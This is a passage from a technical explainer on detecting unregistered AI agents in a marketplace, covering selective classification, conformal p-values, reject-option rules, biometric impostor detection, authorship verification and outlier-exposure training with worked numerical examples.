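A more practical guarantee allows a few errors and works with any trained classifier. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes a target error rate, a small allowed probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and a fresh set of $m$ labelled samples. It searches for a confidence threshold and, at each candidate, uses the errors among the accepted samples to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. For example, if 500 accepted sessions contain no errors, the bound $b$ solves $(1-b)^{500}=\delta$, which gives 1.4% for $\delta=0.001$. The search tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds and divides $\delta$ among them, so the actual bound is a little looser.

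A network that sorted small photographs into ten classes got 6.5% wrong when it had to answer for every image. A selective classification procedure, which let the network abstain when unsure, guaranteed with 99.9% confidence an error rate below 1% while still answering for 79% of the images. The measured error rate on those images was 0.9%. With a 5% guarantee, the network answered for 96% of the images.

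The guarantee holds only if future samples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and unregistered agents break this assumption. Suppose the marketplace has a 1% error guarantee at 80% coverage, and 900 of the next 1,000 sessions come from enrolled agents. It names an agent for 720 of these 900 sessions and gets about 7 wrong. If half of the 100 sessions from unregistered agents also clear the threshold, it makes another 50 errors, and 7.4% of its answers are wrong.

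### Ambiguity is not novelty

Chow's rule abstains on a 2-second session, which fits the fast and slow agents equally well, but it attributes the 9-second session to the slow agent even though that session fits neither. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy makes the same error because every cut-off between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds puts 9 seconds on the slow side. The strategy guarantees zero errors only if one of the two agents produced the session.

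*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), ambiguity rejection occurs where the correct label is ambiguous, and novelty rejection where there was little or no training data. A verdict of "unknown" is a novelty rejection. An abstention under Chow's rule is an ambiguity rejection, so it isn't evidence that the source is unregistered. A session that could be from either agent 3 or agent 4 may well come from one of them.

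More data also affects the two differently. If the marketplace waits for a second session from the same visitor, it can add the log odds from both. If a 2-second session really came from the slow agent, the next session will probably identify it. But when a visitor always pauses for 9 seconds, the second session raises the log odds in favour of the slow agent from 56 to 112, which makes the classifier's wrong answer even more confident.

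Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that, in general, a better cut-off on the top probability can't detect both problems. The classifier's probabilities are conditional on the source being enrolled, so they don't measure the chance that it is an outsider. If a session fits all sixteen enrolled agents equally well, the top probability is 1/16 whether the chance of an outsider is 1% or 99%.

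A classifier can be more confident about a session that probably comes from an outsider than about one from an enrolled agent. Suppose one session has a 95% chance of coming from an outsider, a 4% chance of coming from agent 3 and a 1% chance of coming from some other enrolled agent. A classifier trained only on enrolled agents gives agent 3 a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. Another session certainly comes from an enrolled agent, with a 60% chance of agent 3 and a 40% chance of agent 4, so its top probability is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier attributes the first session to agent 3, though it probably came from an outsider, and abstains on the second.

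### Conformal p-values

A novelty test needs a measure of how unusual a session is for the enrolled agents, and a cut-off with a known error rate. Conformal p-values provide the cut-off for any familiarity score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to compute them. The marketplace sets aside $n$ sessions from an enrolled agent that it did not use to build the score $s$, and compares a new session $x$ with these calibration sessions:

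$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

With 99 calibration sessions, the p-value is a multiple of 0.01. If two of them score no higher than the new session, $p$ is 0.03. A marketplace that flags sessions with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore flags a new session if at most four calibration sessions score no higher than the new one. If the new session comes from the same agent under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of flagging it is 5%.

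The test extends to sixteen agents. The marketplace computes a p-value against each agent's calibration sessions and returns "unknown" only if all sixteen p-values are 0.05 or less. A session from agent 7 still has at most a 5% chance of being falsely rejected, because the verdict requires a low p-value for agent 7 too. But an outsider now has sixteen chances to pass, because a single p-value above 0.05 is enough.

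The 5% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the marketplace might have drawn. The actual false rejection rate depends on which set it drew, and Bates and colleagues give the distribution of that rate, which is Beta(5, 95) for 99 sessions and a 5% limit. For nine in ten calibration sets, the rate lies between about 2% and 9%. Bates and colleagues also offer corrected p-values that hold with high probability for the set at hand. The correction raises p-values, so the test flags fewer outsiders. With 1,000 calibration sessions and an allowed 10% chance that the guarantee fails, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

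Even if the false alarm rate is 5% as intended, 10,000 enrolled sessions will produce about 500 false alarms. The marketplace can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many cases, which limits the average share of flagged sessions that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration sessions. Fisher's method, which pools many p-values into one test, would otherwise be a natural way to judge a visitor by all its sessions, but this dependence makes it invalid. In large samples, with three pooled sessions for every calibration session, its nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes 20.5%.

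Conformal p-values do not limit the rate of false acceptance. An unregistered agent whose pauses match the slow agent's will pass 95% of the time. The guarantee for enrolled sessions would hold even if the score came from a random number generator, which would flag 5% of enrolled sessions and 5% of outsiders. Detecting outsiders depends entirely on the quality of the score, which can't be measured using calibration sessions from enrolled agents.

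The limit on false rejection also no longer holds when an enrolled agent changes. Suppose the score is the distance from the slow agent's average pause, so that a 5% limit accepts sessions with pauses between about 2 and 4 seconds. If an update lowers the agent's average pause to 2 seconds, the test will reject about half of its sessions. The p-values are still correct in a narrow sense, because these sessions don't come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. But the marketplace needs new calibration sessions before the 5% limit applies to the agent again.

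### One price for both refusals

Chow's calculation can include outsiders if the marketplace also sets a price on accepting one. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, use three costs: $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting an enrolled agent, $\varepsilon_2$ for naming an outsider and $\varepsilon_3$ for correctly rejecting one. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions from outsiders, and let $p_O(x)$ and $p_I(x)$ be the probability densities of session $x$ among outsiders and enrolled agents. If $r(x)$ is the expected cost of misnaming an enrolled agent, rejection is cheaper when

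$$\pi p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3 + (1-\pi)p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 < \pi p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 + (1-\pi)p_I(x)\,r(x)$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)p_I(x)$ and rearranging gives their rule:

$$\text{reject if} \quad r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} > \varepsilon_1$$

The rule accounts for ambiguity through $r(x)$ and for novelty through the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form and show that it reduces to Chow's rule when there is no penalty for accepting an outsider.

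In the pause example, suppose any wrong name costs 10 dollars and any check costs 1 dollar. Suppose also that 10% of sessions come from outsiders, whose pauses are spread evenly from 0 to 60 seconds. The rule rejects a session if its two terms add up to more than 1 dollar.

| Average pause | Ambiguity term (dollars) | Novelty term (dollars) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.00 | 0.15 | Reject |
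| 3 seconds | 0.003 | 0.04 | Name the slow agent |
| 9 seconds | Almost 0 | About $8 \times 10^{29}$ | Reject |

This rule handles all three sessions correctly, and the larger term gives the reason for each rejection. The marketplace could ask for more data after an ambiguous session and investigate a novel one.

To use this rule, the marketplace has to know what outsiders look like. With the same session and costs, the novelty term at 3 seconds rises from 0.04 to 2 dollars if all the outsiders are instead copies of an agent with the slow agent's pauses. The rule then sends the slow agent's most typical sessions to staff.

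Narasimhan and colleagues accept that an observer will rarely have a sample of the unknowns in advance, so one of their methods replaces the density ratio with an existing novelty score computed only from known classes. On photographs from 100 known classes, they measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counted both misnamed known images and accepted unknown ones, so lower was better. When the unknowns were house numbers, adding one novelty score to the top probability cut the area from 0.32 to 0.20. When they were pictures of textures, adding the same score raised the area from 0.35 to 0.46, while a different novelty score lowered it to 0.24. A joint rule can therefore do worse than a confidence threshold alone if its novelty score doesn't suit the unknowns that turn up.

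A system can also keep the two scores separate and require a session to pass a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that this clearly improved reliability when the unknown images were very different from the known ones, but made little difference when they were similar. The method may therefore help little in a marketplace whose outsiders run the same models as its enrolled agents.

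### Deciding which verdicts to trust

After accepting or rejecting a text, a system can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and send doubtful decisions to a person. Erlygin and Zaytsev distinguish two sources of doubt for text. Gallery uncertainty is high when a text lies near the boundary between two known classes or near the acceptance threshold. Embedding uncertainty is high when the text is vague or unusual, which makes its embedding unreliable.

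The test used 100 enrolled authors, with three reference documents each, and 100 outsiders. A method scored 1 if it put all the errors first in the review queue and 0 for a random order. When the system was set to accept half of the outsiders' texts, combining distance from the acceptance threshold with text quality scored 0.51, compared with 0.39 for distance alone and 0.15 for text quality alone. At a stricter setting that accepted only a tenth of those texts, the combined score fell to 0.36, and distance alone did slightly worse than a random order.

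The combined score starts from how far the evidence has moved the probabilities from their initial values. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) point out in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* that this doesn't measure the chance of an error. If a text is equally likely to come from either of two known authors, the probabilities have moved a long way, but naming either one will be wrong half the time. On one set of questions sorted by topic, this raw quantity ranked 81% of pairs of one wrong and one right decision in the wrong order, so the earlier method needed another trained model to correct it.

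Their replacement adds up the risks of whichever decision was made. For an accepted text, these are the probability that an outsider wrote it and the probability that a different known author did. For a rejected text, the risk is the probability that any known author wrote it, plus a penalty if the text is too poor a sample for a firm verdict. The replacement beat the earlier method on five of nine image, audio and text benchmarks, by up to 0.19 on the same measure. In a marketplace, the penalty would apply to a session of two clicks, which may look unlike all sixteen agents only because it contains so little behaviour.

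Both methods assume that unknown sources are spread evenly over the space of possible texts, much like the outsiders whose pauses could be anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds. When a text closely resembles agent 4's, they therefore assign a low probability to an outsider having written it. If an unregistered agent did write it, the false acceptance will be near the end of the review queue.

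## Impostor detection in biometrics and authorship

Face, iris and voice recognition systems have had to handle outsiders for decades, because most people who walk past a camera are not on the operator's list. A face recognition system converts each enrolled person's photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and stores it in a gallery. It then scores each new photograph's similarity to every template. If no score reaches the threshold, the system returns no match, just as the marketplace returns "unknown". NIST considers a threshold appropriate where false positives must be rare and people seldom intervene, as in aircraft boarding.

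Police investigators often search without a score threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes searches that return a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, however low their scores. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and a human reviewer has to reject them all. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested the wrong men, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, after face recognition searches.

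### What the error rates count

Biometric researchers keep errors in a single comparison separate from errors in a search of the whole gallery.

| Rate | What the system does | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Compares two different people | The score reaches the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Compares two samples of one person | The score falls short |
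| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for someone who is not enrolled | Any entry reaches the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for someone who is enrolled | The search does not return the right entry |

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is another name for the false acceptance rate. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is a little broader than the false rejection rate, because it can also count cases where the system identifies an enrolled person as someone else. Raising the threshold pushes the false match rate (FMR) and FPIR towards 0, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) and FNIR towards 1.

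These rates normally come from tests with "zero-effort impostors", which are ordinary photographs of other people who aren't pretending to be anyone else. Grother treats deliberate attacks separately. In spoofing, an attacker tries to look as much like someone else as possible, while in evasion he tries to look unlike his own earlier photograph so that a search won't find him. A false match rate of one in a million therefore doesn't mean that a spoofer needs a million attempts.

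An unregistered agent that shops in its usual way is a zero-effort impostor. If its operator makes it copy agent 7's phrasing and timing, the agent is spoofing. Evasion helps an agent get past a list of banned agents, but in the marketplace it would only get the agent labeled "unknown".

### How false acceptance grows with the list

Suppose an outsider has a probability $f$ of falsely matching any one entry. The chance of not matching that entry is $1-f$. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching none of $N$ entries is $(1-f)^N$, so

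$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-f)^N$$

When $Nf$ is much smaller than 1, this is approximately $Nf$, so a list ten times as long produces ten times as many false acceptances. With $f = 0.0001$, or one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the results are:

| Entries on the list | False acceptance rate at $f = 0.0001$ | $f$ needed to keep the rate at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0000016 |
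| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.000000016 |

A fingerprint that works well for sixteen agents can be useless for a registry of 100,000, even if it is no worse at telling any two agents apart.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the chance that an innocent visitor matches someone on the list is 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino gets about five false alarms. The marketplace's list instead contains the agents that are allowed in, so a false match admits an unregistered agent and may bill a registered operator for that agent's purchases.

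The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the list grows, which increases the number of misses. NIST reports that gallery size also affects accuracy in iris recognition. A marketplace could limit the extra misses by observing more of a session before deciding, although ten similar clicks may add little information.

Face recognition now works on very long lists. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells the technology, reports first place in most scenarios of NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation, including searches of a list of 12 million people. It also reports that its algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on photographs from visa applications and border crossings. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1% for an algorithm from NEC. Under the formula, an FPIR of 0.1% on a list of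 12 million would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion.

Not every algorithm follows the formula. Most search by making $N$ separate comparisons, but according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), a significant minority don't. Some adjust outsiders' highest scores to keep the FPIR about the same as the gallery grows. Grother (2011) had already reported both patterns in iris recognition.

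To set a threshold, an evaluator needs searches for people who are known not to be in the gallery. NIST's testers choose a threshold that keeps the FPIR below a limit and then measure the misses. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes results for which the limit was 0.3%. This kind of test is much harder to run on agents. If a test finds no false matches in $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% upper limit on the false match rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.0000016, as the list of 1,000 requires, would take almost two million comparisons. Sixteen agents form only 120 pairs, and extra sessions from the same pairs reveal little about how a new agent would score.

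### Outsiders who resemble many entries

The false match rate also varies between groups of people. Grother shows results for a face recognition algorithm whose FPIR, at a single threshold, was 1 in 16 for East Asian women, while the rate for eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300. An average over everyone would conceal this difference. NIST's model therefore uses a separate false match rate $f_{ij}$ for each pair of groups. If the gallery has $n_j$ people from group $j$, the rate for outsiders from group $i$ is

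$$\text{FPIR}_i = 1-\prod_j (1-f_{ij})^{n_j}$$

For agents, a group could be all those that run the same model. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, and 50 of them run the same model as an outsider. The outsider has a 1% chance of matching each of those 50 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching each of the others, so the formula gives a false acceptance rate of 40%. If the outsider instead runs an unusual model and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching each entry, the rate is 1%.

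Both figures assume independent comparisons. If the 50 agents are nearly identical, a session that matches one will usually match the rest. In the extreme case, the 50 comparisons carry no more risk than one, and the 40% falls to about 2%. NIST lists dependence between results as a problem when extrapolating from tests. The FPIR cannot exceed the sum of the individual false match rates, whatever the dependence, so a cautious marketplace could plan around that sum (51% here).

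### Better than people in general

A session might score 80 against agent 7's samples because it came from agent 7, or because it is so ordinary that it scores about 80 against everyone. Cohort normalisation distinguishes these cases by comparing the session with a set of other agents, called the cohort:

$$s'(x,a)=\frac{s(x,a)-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the average and standard deviation of the session's scores against the cohort. If the session scores 80 against agent 7, and its scores against the cohort average 78 with a standard deviation of 4, the normalised score is only 0.5.

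Normalisation can also help the system accept a genuine session recorded under unusual conditions. When agent 12 negotiated in Portuguese, its score dropped to 40. But Portuguese text should also score badly against other agents' English samples. If those scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, agent 12's normalised score is 4, which is a strong match. In face recognition, NIST found that normalising with background images improved both verification and open-set identification. Normalisation takes more computation, however, because checking even one claimed identity requires many comparisons. NIST points out that when the gallery itself is the comparison set, any change to it also requires recomputing the normalisation.

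Speaker recognition researchers developed a related approach, the universal background model. They train one statistical model on recordings of many speakers to represent speech in general, then adapt a copy of it to each enrolled speaker. The score for a recording $x$ and a claimed speaker $a$ is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x,a)=\ln p(x \mid a)-\ln p(x \mid \text{background})$$

A positive score means that the recording fits the claimed speaker better than it fits speakers in general.

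If the background model in the pause example spreads pauses evenly from 0 to 60 seconds, a 3-second session is 48 times as likely under the slow agent's model as under the background model, so $\Lambda$ is 3.9. For the 9-second session, $\Lambda$ is −68, and the test rejects it. Franc and colleagues' rule for rejecting outsiders used the same kind of ratio and required the density of outsiders' sessions, which a background model estimates in practice.

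The estimate's accuracy depends on the population used to train the background model. If the marketplace trained that model on human visitors, almost any agent's session would fit agent 7 better than the background, and the test would accept outsiders just because they are agents. The background population needs to contain many agents, including some that run agent 7's model for other operators.

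### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

*Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett et al., 1998) tested whether some speakers cause more errors than others. Sheep are ordinary speakers, whom systems handle well. Goats are hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of the misses. Systems are unusually likely to mistake other people for lambs, and to mistake wolves for other people. The wolves in this study were zero-effort impostors, meaning that they weren't trying to imitate anyone and their voices just happened to score highly.

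The data came from NIST's 1998 speaker recognition evaluation. Doddington and colleagues analysed only women recorded with one type of microphone, to exclude differences caused by sex or microphone type. They used one system's scores for about 400,000 comparisons between different speakers. If all speakers were equally easy to confuse, their average scores would differ only by chance. The tests rejected this hypothesis for goats, lambs and wolves at the 1% significance level. At a threshold that missed 1% of genuine recordings, the most goat-like quarter of the speakers produced 75% of the misses.

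Doddington and colleagues think people probably fall along a continuum rather than into these separate types. They also warn that the telephone a speaker used might explain some of the differences. Lamb-like speakers were slightly more likely to be wolf-like too, with a correlation of about 0.26, but neither trait seemed related to being a goat.

An enrolled agent that runs a popular model in an unmodified harness is probably a lamb, since many outsiders will behave the same way. If all sixteen agents shared one threshold, most false acceptances would fall on that agent, and its operator would receive most of the wrong bills. The marketplace could set a stricter threshold for that agent, but it would then reject more of the agent's genuine sessions. An attacker who can choose which agent to impersonate would look for a lamb, so the average false match rate understates the risk.

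### The impostors method for authorship

Authorship researchers also compare a text with other people's texts. Koppel and Winter (2014), in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, address the case where the author may not be on any list of candidates. A similarity threshold alone doesn't work very well, because two texts can be similar just because they share a topic or genre. Their method instead tests whether document $X$ is consistently closer to document $Y$ than to a set of "impostors", which are texts by other people. Buz, in *Who wrote the web?*, sets out the procedure, which is roughly as follows:

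1. Collect impostor texts, preferably in the same genre as $Y$. None may be by the author of $X$ or of $Y$.
2. Count short sequences of characters in every text. Koppel and Winter used the 100,000 most frequent sequences of up to four characters.
3. Pick a random subset of these sequences, and check whether $X$ is more similar to $Y$ than to every impostor.
4. Repeat step 3 about 100 times with different subsets.
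5. Attribute both texts to the same author if $Y$ wins a large enough share of the rounds.

The random subsets make it harder for a few topic words to decide the result. If $X$ and $Y$ are similar only because both mention the same football club, $Y$ will tend to lose the rounds that leave out the sequences from those mentions. A version for the programming language R, described in R Documentation's *imposters*, uses half the features and half the impostors in each round by default.

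Koppel and Winter tested the method on 500 pairs of 500-word blog excerpts. In half of the pairs, the same blogger wrote both excerpts. The method was right for 87.4% of the pairs when the impostors came from other blogs, and for 83.2% when they came from web searches. A conventional classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs reached 79.6%, and the best plain similarity threshold reached 74.2%. In the 2013 PAN competition on authorship identification, the version described in *Authorship verification using the impostors method* (Seidman, 2013) ranked first overall.

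In a related experiment with 500 candidate bloggers, the method named a blogger only if that blogger was the closest match in at least 80% of the rounds. It wrongly named a blogger for 5.5% of 1,000 texts by people outside the list, which is its false acceptance rate. But it correctly identified the author of only 22.2% of the texts by listed bloggers. When it named someone, it was right 90.2% of the time.

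Adding names to the list increases false acceptances in the formula for $N$ independent comparisons, but it does not necessarily do so here, because the candidates compete with one another. When an outsider wrote the text, an added candidate may win some of the rounds that would otherwise have led to a false match with another blogger.

The marketplace could use other agents' messages as impostors to check whether a visitor is agent 7. The impostors would need to include some agents that run agent 7's model. Otherwise, an outsider with that model could win round after round and pass as agent 7. A 500-word sample is also more than most shopping sessions produce, although a long negotiation might supply one.

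### Where agents differ from people

People change slowly, over years. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women whose enrolled photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, when faces change fastest. An agent can change overnight, when its operator updates the model. The marketplace then needs new samples and proof, other than behaviour, that they come from the same agent. Otherwise an outsider could falsely announce an update to agent 7 and enrol its own behaviour under that name.

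Exact copies are also far more common among agents than among people. Identical twins often defeat face recognition, but by Grother's figures they make up only about 0.7% of people in the United States. Anyone with the files for a model and its harness can run as many copies as they can pay for. If a copy has the same settings and tasks as the original, its sessions come from the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two apart better than chance. Collecting more text or clicks won't help, although a better camera or a second biometric may separate twins.

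Background models depend on a fairly stable population. People who enrol next year will have faces and voices much like those already in the training data, so a large sample of the current population is a reasonable guide to future outsiders. But new agents may run on models that did not exist when the marketplace collected its cohort, so a false match rate measured on last year's agents may not apply to them, no matter how many comparisons it was based on.

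Deliberate imitation is easier as well. Grother notes that an attacker can easily get a photograph of someone's face from social media, but a usable image of an iris is harder to get. An agent's outputs are more like faces, because a competitor can hire agent 7, record its messages and train another model to imitate them.

Biometric systems can defend against spoofing by checking for a live person, such as with a challenge that a photograph can't pass. They have more trouble with morphs, which blend two people's faces into one photograph so that both can use the same passport. According to Grother, a detector trained on morphs from one program can recognise other morphs from that program, but it doesn't generalise to morphing methods that weren't in its training data. Comparing the passport photograph with a live photograph of the traveller generalises better, because the traveller's own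 face provides independent evidence. An observer who has only an agent's text and actions has no comparable evidence to check them against.

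## Training on known unknowns

When staff confirm that a session came from an outsider, the marketplace can use it to train its detector, as a labelled example of an agent it has not enrolled. Dhamija and colleagues call an outside source a known unknown if the detector's builder has examples of it, and an unknown unknown otherwise. By extension, enrolled agents are known knowns. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) finds the term "known unknown" more confusing than helpful and uses "negative classes" instead.

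The marketplace can collect only a limited number of known unknowns, and new kinds of outsider keep appearing. Training on the known unknowns is useful to the extent that it helps detect these new kinds.

### An "other" class

The simplest method adds one more output to the classifier. The marketplace's classifier would get a seventeenth class, "other", for every outside session in the training data. The network then trains on the usual loss with weights:

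$$J(x) = -w_c \ln P(c \mid x), \qquad w_c = \frac{N}{C N_c}$$

Here $c$ is the true class, $C$ is the number of classes including "other", $N$ is the number of training sessions and $N_c$ is the number from class $c$. Bisgin and colleagues use these weights because outside examples usually outnumber those of any one known class.

In the pause example, suppose the marketplace adds sessions from an outside agent whose pauses average 5 seconds, with the same spread as the enrolled agents' pauses. The boundary between the slow agent and "other" then falls at 4 seconds, so the classifier now rejects the 9-second session. But if the outside agent's pauses average 2 seconds, the classifier puts the odds at about 200 billion to 1 that the 9-second session came from the slow agent rather than "other". Training fits the "other" class to the outside agent's sessions, so whether the classifier rejects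 a session far from them depends on which side of the boundary it happens to fall.

Dhamija and colleagues object that a single "other" class forces the network to map all unknowns to one region of its feature space. An unknown that resembles agent 3 and another that resembles agent 11 would both have to map to that region, even if they have little in common.

### Entropic open-set and objectosphere losses

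Their alternative adds no output. The entropic open-set loss instead pushes the network to spread its probability evenly over the $K$ enrolled classes when it sees an outside example:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\ln P(a \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from enrolled agent } a \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \ln P(b \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

With sixteen agents, the loss for an outside session is lowest, at 2.77, when every agent gets a probability of 1/16. If the network gives one agent 0.85 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is 4.33. After training, the marketplace can apply an ordinary threshold to the top probability.

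The objectosphere loss also exploits the tendency of networks to respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs. Let $F(x)$ be the feature vector that feeds the logits. The loss penalises enrolled sessions whose vectors are shorter than a minimum length $\xi$, and outside sessions for any length above zero:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is enrolled} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

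Dhamija and colleagues retrained their small digit network with handwritten Latin letters as known unknowns, then tested it on Devanagari characters. They also trained a larger network to classify ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For its known unknowns, they used half of the category groups in a collection of 100 other classes, and they tested it on the other half and on house numbers. The table gives the share of known images that each network classified correctly at a cut-off that let through 1% of the unknowns.

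| Training | Devanagari characters | Other half of the 100 classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 8% | 23% | 46% |
| "Other" class | 75% | 34% | 48% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 96% | 35% | 43% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97% | 36% | 51% |

The very large gains in the first column probably come in large part from the similarity between Latin letters and Devanagari characters. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than training with no unknowns. Training on letters protected the digit network against colour photographs, but training on photographs did not protect it against letters.

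### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the few chosen classes with large, varied collections. Their method usually starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$E_{\text{enrolled}}\left[-\ln P(a \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, E_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \ln P(b \mid x')\right]$$

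For a detector that thresholds the top probability, this is the entropic open-set loss with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Other detectors need a different second term.

In the original experiments, exposure to small images from the web raised average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 for a classifier with ten known classes, and from 0.73 to 0.88 for one with 100. With Wikipedia sentences as the training outliers, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 0.62 to 0.89 for one that judged film reviews. The training outliers were separate from the test unknowns, so these figures reflect some transfer. For example, a house-number classifier got better at rejecting emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs.

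When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images, the network memorised the noise and rejected new unknowns no better than before. More varied outliers helped, up to a point. On a summary measure that gives more weight to rare unknowns, the score was 78.5% with ten outside classes and 85.1% with 30, and going beyond 50 barely helped. By that standard, a handful of outside agents is a small sample.

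Text outliers worked better after the researchers processed them to look more like the known texts. Without that step, a network can learn easy cues unrelated to the task. The marketplace would risk this problem if it recorded outside agents in a test lab but recorded enrolled agents in live trade, because its detector might learn only to tell the lab from the live site.

*AP-OOD* (2026) notes that training outliers rarely fully represent later unknowns, so researchers use huge text collections as a stand-in. A marketplace probably can't download a comparable collection of agent sessions, but it has its own traffic.

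### Learning from unlabelled traffic

That traffic mixes enrolled agents with outsiders, and nobody has labelled it. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, model such "wild" data as

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)P_{\text{enrolled}} + \pi P_{\text{outside}}$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of outsiders. Their method, WOODS, minimises the share of wild samples that the detector accepts as enrolled. It does so under two constraints: the detector may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled enrolled samples, and the classifier must still name enrolled samples about as well as before.

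Suppose the traffic contains 900 enrolled sessions and 100 from outsiders, and $\alpha$ is 5%. A detector that rejects 5% of all sessions at random accepts 950. One that rejects 5% of the enrolled sessions and all the outsiders' sessions accepts 855. The marketplace can see these totals without knowing who sent which session. Once the detector has rejected the 5% of enrolled sessions it is allowed to, it can lower the total only by rejecting outsiders' sessions.

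Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for a simple version of the problem, that the detector's performance approaches the best achievable as the amount of data grows. The bound on the remaining gap is proportional to $1/\pi$, so for the same amount of data it is ten times as large when 1% of the traffic comes from outsiders as when 10% does. The proof requires the enrolled sessions in the traffic to resemble the labelled ones. Otherwise the method could lower the total by rejecting agent 12's sessions in Portuguese, which neither constraint covers.

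The guarantee covers only outsiders like those in the traffic. In an experiment with 100 known image classes, unknowns made up 10% of the unlabelled mix, and the cut-off accepted 95% of known images. The detector wrongly accepted 0.5% of new house numbers when the unknowns in the mix were also house numbers, but 72% when they were assorted web images. The score that WOODS builds on had accepted 86% without any unlabelled data, so the web images did help. But a Mahalanobis score, which used no unknowns, accepted only 58%.

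### Recognising one image generator

*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (Thieu, Zhang and Bai, 2026) applies this approach to AI-generated images. The task is to verify whether a given image came from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 or from any other source. A ready-made network called CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier classifies the image from those numbers.

They first trained the classifier on 200 labelled images from DALL·E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators. They then fine-tuned it on 938 unlabelled images, which stood in for a collection from the internet. These came in equal parts from fourteen sources: real photographs, twelve other generators and DALL·E 3 itself. The fine-tuning treats every unlabelled image as "not DALL·E 3", which is wrong for one in fourteen. To limit the damage, it requires the average loss on the labelled images to stay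 at no more than twice its original value:

$$\min_{w}\; A_{\text{wild}}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{\text{labelled}}(w) \le 2\,A_{\text{labelled}}(w_0)$$

Here $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $w_0$ for their values before fine-tuning. $A_{\text{wild}}$ is the average loss on the unlabelled images, with each treated as "not DALL·E 3", and $A_{\text{labelled}}$ is the average loss on the labelled ones. In practice the researchers minimise a weighted sum of the two losses and choose the weighting so that the labelled loss stays near the limit. For comparison, they also tried pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier labels the images it is at least 90% confident about and retrains on them.

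Three generators had been hard to tell from DALL·E 3. The table gives the AUROC for each, with 600 test images per generator.

| Generator | Labelled images only | With pseudo-labelling | With constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| Firefly | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.927 |

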